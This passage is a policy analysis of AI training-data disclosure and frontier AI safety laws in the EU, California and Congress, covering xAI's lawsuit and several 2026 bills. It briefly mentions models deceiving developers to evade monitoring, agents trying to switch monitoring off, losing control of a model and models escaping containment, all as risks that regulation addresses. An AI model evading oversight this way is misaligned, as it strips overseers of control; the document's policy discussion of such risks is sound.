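The approach of enforcement clearly affected when companies completed their summaries. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated July 2, more than seven months after Gemini 3 came out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI finished the summary a day before the model went on the European market.

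By August 7 the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Later that month the AI Office sent formal requests about training data to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, had published no detailed summary and had taken no part in informal talks about compliance. By early December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, with 46 apparently missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer on the list in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since been added. The requests may have prompted some of the new summaries, though the AI Office hasn't named the companies it wrote to.

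The number of missing summaries is uncertain because developers may use one summary for several models if its contents would be identical, and because it isn't always clear when a new version is a separate model. Still, some gaps are odd. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but not for 4.5 or 4.6.

More summaries are now available, but their quality has not improved as much. OpenAI's summaries get a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's get a C and a D+. The best grades go to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France, which have much less to lose by being open than a company with expensive private data.

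*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no developer had named the websites it scraped, although the template requires a list. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions they had used. The paper also reports that the illegal content section of xAI's summary for Grok mentions no measures to remove child sexual abuse material.

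### OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published documents under both laws, and comparing them can show how much the wording of the rules matters. Its California document, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is a few paragraphs long. Its European one, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages.

| | California | EU, for GPT-6 Astra |
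|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All OpenAI's systems together | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases |
| Datasets named | None | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Websites scraped | None named | Types of site, such as "legal and government resources" |
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Licensed data | Data from unnamed partners | Partnerships that "may include" private content |
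| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for scraped data |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, partly from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 |

OpenAI disclosed more under the European template. It named its web crawler, GPTBot, which website owners can block, and said it had trained the model on some users' conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. But it didn't have to state how much synthetic data it used.

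OpenAI ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", for the template's question about whether it has licensed data from rights holders. The difference between 2013 and 2018 may have an innocent explanation, such as the earlier date including pages that someone else collected, but a reader can't tell. The size range is also too wide to help outsiders estimate training compute, because 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same box and would give estimates nine times apart.

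California's law requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets", and it's doubtful that a reference to "publicly available data" identifies a source. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) noted that the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to become the template for other developers. Sokhansanj found both documents very general, especially OpenAI's. xAI, which had already sued over the law, also named only broad groups of data in the summary it posted on December 30, 2025.

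### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued.

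xAI's first claim is that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can count as property. The company argues that publication would destroy the secret altogether. Failing that, it argues that the law interferes with its property so badly that California owes compensation. For the second argument, courts weigh the economic loss, the public purpose and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy. Hattingh knows of no case in which the first argument has succeeded for a trade secret. The second is more conventional, and the law's reach back to 2022 helps it, because a company can't go back and decide not to release an old model.

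Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified one. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI developers use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that its methods of cleaning them were unusual. xAI can still produce evidence of this later.

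The speech claim came closer to succeeding. A law that makes a company address the public directly usually faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. xAI objected that California wanted to expose biased data and so influence what xAI's models produce. The judge traced the language about bias to the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the law.

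Bernal then applied the intermediate test and found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), leaves xAI a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than necessary.

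Finally, xAI argued that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of the company's case and mentioned the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosure, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

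The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, but the court's reasoning could matter far more than the law itself, which a proposal in Congress would override. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. That looks unlikely, because the same court's climate decision nine days before the hearing suggests it would probably let California require companies to disclose their emissions, and facts about a company's own training data resemble emissions figures.

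### How specific a summary can be

To answer the trade-secret claim, California's lawyers stress that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions. But under the intermediate test, the state must also show that these descriptions help consumers, which is harder to do the vaguer they are. Developers also still don't know how little detail is enough. The state would not rule out action against xAI over its brief summary, which is part of why Bernal let the company sue.

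Summaries as general as OpenAI's California document should easily survive a trade-secret challenge, but they are nearly useless to the people who most want them. An illustrator learns only that OpenAI trained on images, some of which may be under copyright, which she would already have assumed. The European summaries are somewhat better, mainly because they name the crawlers, which website owners can then block, although blocking only prevents future copying.

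A list of scraped domains would be much more useful, and the trade-secret argument against it is reasonable but not overwhelming. Website owners can often see in their own records that GPTBot has visited, so much of the information is already available to them separately. Rivals lack the whole list, ranked by size, and xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show them what to collect. The Commission decided in 2025 that listing the top tenth of domains was a fair compromise. It has had the power to insist on the list since August, but OpenAI's September summary suggests that developers don't yet expect it to do so.

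Copyright holders could get most of what they need without a public list if developers had to answer individual requests. Each answer would concern one owner's works, so a competitor would learn little from it. The Commission has only recommended a limited version of this. In California, OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged legislators in December 2025 not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Gray pointed to the company's growing cooperation with publishers, such as its contract with the Associated Press. But authors who have no contract can't easily negotiate one unless they know whether OpenAI used their books.

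Individual answers would not help safety researchers, who need to see the sources as a whole. In Europe, the AI Office can already demand a confidential account of where a model's data came from. It could let independent experts use that account to look for planted text and leaked test questions, without the developer having to publish its sources.

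## Bills in the US Congress and the bargain over state law

Congress has never required developers to disclose how they train or test frontier models. Much of the tech industry wants a single national rule in place of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and only Congress can provide one. The main federal bill of 2026 therefore began as a trade in which developers would accept federal duties and Congress would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subjects.

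### Two attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation without putting federal duties on developers in exchange. They added the moratorium to a budget bill, which could pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, so the Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

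President Trump next tried an executive order, which he signed on December 11, 2025. It couldn't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

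Federal pressure had some effect on individual states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a House committee approved a Republican's bill on frontier AI without dissent, but the bill died after the White House told a Senate leader it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

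After the 99–1 vote, preemption had little chance of passing Congress on its own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it accepted that there would at least be a standard. Legislators then had to decide how strict a standard developers would accept in exchange for preempting state laws.

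### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer on June 4, 2026, with a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft also covered cybersecurity, research and jobs. Its main duties would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue.

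Each company would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check its compliance. Before releasing a model, it would have had to tell the public which risks it had assessed, what it had found and how it had responded. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The duty to report incidents was broader than California's in one respect, because an incident could count even if it harmed nobody. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

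In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models. They could still have regulated what happens once a model is in use and kept laws that apply to every kind of business. Trahan's office said the proposal would override California's law on training-data summaries, AB 2013, and part of a law on labeling AI-generated content. The office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized".

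The override and the transparency and audit duties would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had a reason to support renewing the federal duties, because they would have faced the state laws again if Congress had let both the override and the duties lapse.

Few of the people who wanted stronger rules were persuaded. Critics of the override included Public Citizen, the digital rights group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, while two technology trade groups supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state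 floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

On paper, the federal duties were stricter than most of what the draft would have replaced. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, and those are yearly. But if the federal rules had turned out to be too weak, states could not have added to them until the three years were up. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state law made it harmful on balance.

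### The FRONTIER Act of July

The draft might have had to go through as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its writers split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

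The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model above 10^26 operations and divides them by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The lower revenue threshold covers some companies that are exempt from the heavier state duties. A startup that spent $2 billion on AI development but earned only $60 million in revenue over three years would be "large" under the bill, though far below California's threshold of $500 million a year.

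| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Public | Within a year of enactment, then reviewed yearly |
| Transparency report, or model card | All frontier developers | Public | By the time a model is released |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Commerce Department, in confidence | Within 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Commerce Department, in confidence | Every three months, or as agreed with the department |
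| Audit of whether the developer follows its framework | Large developers | Public, with redactions | Yearly |
| Assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate | Very large developers | Commerce Department, and the public with redactions | At least every six months |

Much of this comes from the state laws, but the bill fixes several of their weaknesses. Stolen weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and so would losing control of a model. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face if its models were above the compute threshold. A developer that redacts a published document would have to send the complete version to the Commerce Department. The department could also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would let it reject vague ones. State attorneys general could request the incident and internal-use reports and sue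 under the federal law. A company that withheld an incident report for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California.

The last row of the table goes beyond anything in the state laws. A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas the Illinois auditor will check whether the company kept them. Suppose the verifier finds that a company's monitoring often misses agents that try to switch the monitoring off. The verifier would recommend a fix and send its report to the company and the department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that is adequate. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

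The secretary could then order the company to stop using, releasing or developing the model. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, which the secretary could renew. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and it could challenge a final order in court.

This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. After the sudden export controls on Anthropic in June, companies would value that protection. Officials could still restrict a model without using the procedure if they cited another reason, such as espionage.

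### What the July bill gave away

The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would do so permanently. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Laws protecting children and rules for the companies and people who use AI would survive. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the summaries it requires aren't about catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protections also appear to fall outside the three areas, and the July bill has none of its own.

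It isn't clear whether the bill would override existing state laws such as California's SB 53. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new" state laws, so California might argue that the bill doesn't cover SB 53. But the bill would also forbid states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that it would override existing laws too. A court would probably have to decide.

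The narrower override won over Public Knowledge, which had criticized the June draft but endorsed the bill. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the override would start at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to build.

The timing objection is a good one. If Congress had passed the July text on March 1, 2027, states would have lost their powers that day, but developers would have had until March 2028 to publish a federal framework. The Commerce Department would have had until late August 2027 to write the rules for verifiers. Once it licensed the first suitable verifier, very large developers would have had up to a year to hire one. For much of that time, developers might have had no enforceable duty to publish a framework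 anywhere in the country. The sponsors could easily have fixed this by delaying the override until the federal duties began.

Two less prominent provisions are also worrying. The department could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The compute threshold already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, and Congress would have to pass another law to reduce it. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Verifiers would therefore have less reason than financial auditors to stand up to their clients. They could lose their licenses for approving unsafe models, but only if the department is willing to act.

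### Trahan's revision

On November 19, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revised bill replaces the override with "floor preemption", which makes the federal rules a minimum and leaves in force any state law that protects people better. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the wording of the duties may still change.

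The revision keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models. The difference for developers is what states could add to each duty:

- Model cards. States could ask for more than the federal list, such as how long outside testers had the model and whether the developer restricted what they could say. The July bill would have ruled this out.
- Risk plans. New York's demand that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks would survive if it was stricter than the Commerce Department's minimum. Under the July bill, only the federal minimum would have counted.
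- Incident reports. The 72-hour federal deadline in the July bill already beats California's 15 days. But if California adopts the 48-hour deadline that its agencies recommended in November, a floor would let it stand.
- Verifiers. California could go ahead with the idea of assigning auditors to companies itself.

Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective, and that isn't always obvious. A state law might have a shorter deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident. Developers would probably take such cases to court.

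The industry complains that a floor leaves companies with up to fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is weak evidence against a floor for frontier models, because it covers state AI laws of every kind and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. Only three states have frontier laws, and those are similar enough for a developer to write one framework for all of them.

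The more immediate cost of the revision is that Obernolte has not signed on to it. Trahan says they are still talking.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Like FRONTIER, it would require developers to let outside evaluators assess their models and practices for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

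The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that to block one, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to it or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft would override the three states' frontier laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

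Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after losing two models in an evening. But FRONTIER's hearing and court review would meet most of that concern while letting the government act first in an emergency. The lack of power to update the rules is harder to excuse. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. If Anthropic expects this, it should not want rules that only Congress can change.

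The draft improved on the July FRONTIER bill in some ways. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Bills that ask for less

Other legislators have proposed requiring a single kind of disclosure. In February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act. Before releasing a generative model, the bill would require a developer to give the Register of Copyrights, who heads the federal copyright office, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of all the copyrighted works used to build it, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). This summary would be more useful to an author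 than those OpenAI publishes under California's law, depending on what officials accept as sufficient.

The Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran is working on a bill that would make developers report security breaches and other incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Kyler (2026) in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*.

On September 24, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill that would require certain AI companies to disclose more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC already polices companies that deceive the public, so it is a natural choice to enforce public disclosures, but its work has less to do with confidential reports about dangerous capabilities.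 It has also sided with the administration on state law. In July it proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

### MONITOR and SAFE

In early December, legislators released two proposals that go well beyond disclosure. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

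| | Revised FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | No approval, but the government can block it | Government approval | To meet government safety standards |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

Under MONITOR, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator before each release. That would make disclosure much easier to enforce, because a company that withheld its test results couldn't sell its model. The 2024 Commerce rule and the state laws rely on fines instead.

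SAFE would give the government information that developers might not have, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues write that the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

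The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE would take 18 months to come into force. If it passed in mid-2027, most of its duties wouldn't apply until about the end of 2028. The government would need some of that time to hire evaluators who can test frontier models, but a duty to report incidents doesn't need 18 months of preparation.

### Who can block a bill, and what each side could trade

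From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to their 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

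Democrats may also hinder each other. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

The election made preemption more valuable to the industry and less attractive to Democrats. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass frontier laws if Congress does nothing. In June, Trahan was offering a three-year override of state laws to get any federal duties. By November she no longer had to offer one, because Democrats were about to control Congress and the strictest state laws would remain in place if talks failed.

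Democrats can still offer companies concessions. They could offer a single federal form that every state accepts, which would save companies work without weakening any duty. They could also offer the July bill's limits on emergency orders, which protect companies from another sudden shutdown. Some Democrats might accept a temporary override of state law if the federal rules matched the strictest state law on each subject. In exchange, companies could accept verifiers and a broad definition of an incident. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

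The two sides may be closer than their slogans suggest. At a December 1 debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that companies wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes broad preemption, wanted Congress to match the best state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. A strong enough federal law could satisfy both. All three state laws already accept comparable federal rules in place of at least some of their own, so Congress could give companies much of the uniformity they want, without preempting state law, by writing rules at least as strict as the states'.

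Republican leaders could still insist on more. John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, has been negotiating a broader safety law with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Republicans will lose their majority in January, but a bill will still need some of their votes.

None of these proposals had become law by December 4. Obernolte had hoped for a House vote on a combined package in December, but bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3 will have to be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1. In Utah's coming session, Doug Fiefia plans to bring back his bill, which the White House called unfixable.

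## Which obligations survived, and why

The bills before Congress mostly recombine duties that legislators have been proposing since 2023. A few of these duties are in every frontier AI law that has passed, while others were dropped from nearly all of them.

In the table, "weakened" means a duty took effect, or will take effect, in a milder form than in an earlier draft. "Removed" means legislators cut the duty, or it was lost when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or President Trump revoked the 2023 order. "Never proposed" means none of the main drafts contained it. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, and entries marked "Code" apply only to companies that signed the Code.

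| Obligation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | EU rules | 2023 federal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Removed | Never proposed | Removed | Never proposed | Enacted | Removed |
| Training-data summary | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Enacted | Never proposed |
| Published safety framework | Removed | Weakened | Weakened | Enacted | Weakened (Code) | Never proposed |
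| Duty to follow it | Removed | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted | Enacted (Code) | Never proposed |
| Evaluation results at release | Removed | Weakened | Enacted | Enacted | Weakened (Code) | Removed |
| Internal-deployment reports | Removed | Weakened | Enacted | Enacted | Never proposed | Never proposed |
| Incident reports | Removed | Weakened | Weakened | Enacted | Enacted | Never proposed |
| Independent audit | Removed | Removed | Removed | Weakened | Weakened (Code) | Never proposed |
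| Government testing before release | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed | Never proposed |

This comparison makes Illinois look better than it should, because its legislators mostly copied wording that Californians had already weakened. New York's law requires developers to publish a summary of their test results, but it dropped the duty to keep records that would let an outsider repeat the tests. The EU's entry for audits refers to outside evaluations of the model. The Commission can also test a model itself, but developers don't have to wait for those tests before releasing it.

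The EU entry for internal deployment is the least certain. Charnock and colleagues list the Code among the rules that their proposed disclosures could serve, but the Code apparently has no separate periodic report like the one in the state laws. California requires a training-data summary through AB 2013, not through either of its frontier bills.

No state requires notice of a training run, though two came close. In March 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The certificate would have gone to a new state division, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The version that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial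 Intelligence Models Act*, would only have required developers to publish their safety protocol before training and send a copy to the attorney general. New York's first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required the same of a company about to train the model that would first bring it under the act. Legislators cut that clause within three months.

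The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but doesn't require the company to tell the state that it has started. New York and Illinois will at least publish lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, so outsiders will know which companies consider themselves covered.

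SB 1047 also had the strongest duty on internal use. Within 30 days of first using a model for anything beyond training and testing, even inside the company, a developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of the harms the model could cause. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it.

The table omits one important loss. SB 1047 and New York's first draft both required a safety protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. None of the three state laws has that clause. The closest is New York's requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks.

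### How drafters weaken a duty

Most of the changes between first draft and final text fall into seven types.

- Fewer companies covered. SB 1047 at first included models likely to perform as well as those trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators dropped that clause, which might have caught many of the efficient models that now fall below the threshold.
- A later start. Illinois moved its first audits from 2027 to 2028. Start dates also determine when the public gets official figures: California's first yearly summary of incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.
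- A regulator instead of the public. California's legislators moved companies' assessments of internal use from their websites to a confidential state file.
- Summaries instead of results. The state laws ask for summaries of risk assessments, which a developer can put in its usual system card. The Illinois General Assembly added that large developers' summaries must be machine-readable, which will make them easier to compare but no more detailed.
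- Narrower definitions. In all three states, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt.
- Smaller penalties. New York's first draft set the maximum fine at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for repeat violations. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, that would have been $50 million and $150 million. The final law allows $1 million and $3 million.
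- Compliance through another scheme. A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated some developers as complying if they agreed to be bound by the EU's Code or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for much the same thing.

Some of these changes are reasonable. A later start gives auditors time to hire, and letting developers use an equally strict federal form saves work without hiding anything. A good way to limit the risk is to require developers that report incidents under federal rules to send the state a copy at the same time, as the New York State Senate (2026) does.

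The narrower definitions have probably done the most damage so far, because they kept the break-in at Hugging Face outside the reporting rules. The smaller fines have mattered less. California's attorney general relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI over the break-in.

### Testing the explanations

Six factors could plausibly explain why some duties survive. Three are about the duty itself: whether companies already do it, whether it exposes anything of commercial value, and whether organized users want it. These could explain why legislators keep one duty in a bill and cut another. The other three are a divided industry, a recent disaster and an executive with a veto. They affect the whole bill, so they better explain whether it passes and how much its sponsors have to give up.

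Existing practice fits the table well. The leading developers were publishing frameworks and system cards before any law required them, and SB 53's supporters used this to argue for the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) quotes the Secure AI Project and its allies calling the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Similarly, most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act required it.

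The EU's training-data summary requirement and the Toxics Release Inventory both count against this explanation. The largest AI developers had published only brief descriptions of their data before the AI Act, and many factories had never added up the figures that the Inventory made them publish.

Practice can also follow the law. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Charnock and colleagues worry that developers could treat proposed standards as a ceiling. Developers could treat a law that copies current practice the same way.

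Commercial secrecy explains why reports on internal models are confidential and why developers want training-data summaries to be vague. It can't explain the treatment of stolen weights, because reports of thefts would have been confidential anyway. California also cut the disclosure of how many days an outside evaluator had with a model, though rivals would learn little from it.

Organized users helped save the older laws. Investors would have felt the loss of company filings, and states and environmental groups fought for the emissions reports. The SEC's climate rule doesn't fit this pattern, because the SEC is trying to repeal it even though many rich, well-organized investors wanted the data.

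SB 53 also had many supporters. In September 2025 the Senate's analysts listed 48 organizations in favor and eight against, but legislators had already removed the audit requirement. Most of the 48 were campaign groups, unions and research organizations. Few of them would have used an audit report in their daily work, which may be why the requirement was dropped despite their support for the bill.

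OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill is the best evidence that a divided industry helps obligations survive. But developers were also divided over SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. A split probably helps most when large companies accept the disputed obligation itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic accepted audits in Illinois.

Disasters speed up legislation. The 1929 crash, the Bhopal gas leak and the Firestone tire deaths all led to disclosure laws, and the Firestone law came within three months of the recall. But California and New York passed their frontier AI laws without a comparable AI disaster. In the almost five months since the Hugging Face break-in, legislators and officials have proposed stronger reporting duties but enacted none.

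In the United States, individual executives did a lot of the weakening. Newsom vetoed one bill and his staff helped shape the next, Hochul rewrote another, and Trump ended federal reporting by signing an order. The main evidence against this explanation comes from the EU, where no single official could veto the Code but its drafters still cut the published frameworks down to summaries. In New York, legislators removed the audits six months before Hochul rewrote the bill, though they may have been anticipating her objections.

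None of the six is enough on its own. A simpler rule fits the state laws better: duties survived when developers kept control of what they disclosed. Developers write their own frameworks, choose their own tests and make the first judgment about whether an incident counts. California rejected requirements for audits, repeatable test records and detailed accounts of outside evaluators' access, all of which would have reduced that control.

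The Illinois audit is only a partial exception, because the developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report. The EU's notice of training runs is a clearer exception. It is easy to find a rule that fits cases one already knows, so the next round of bargaining will be a better test of this rule.

### Why the evidence is thin

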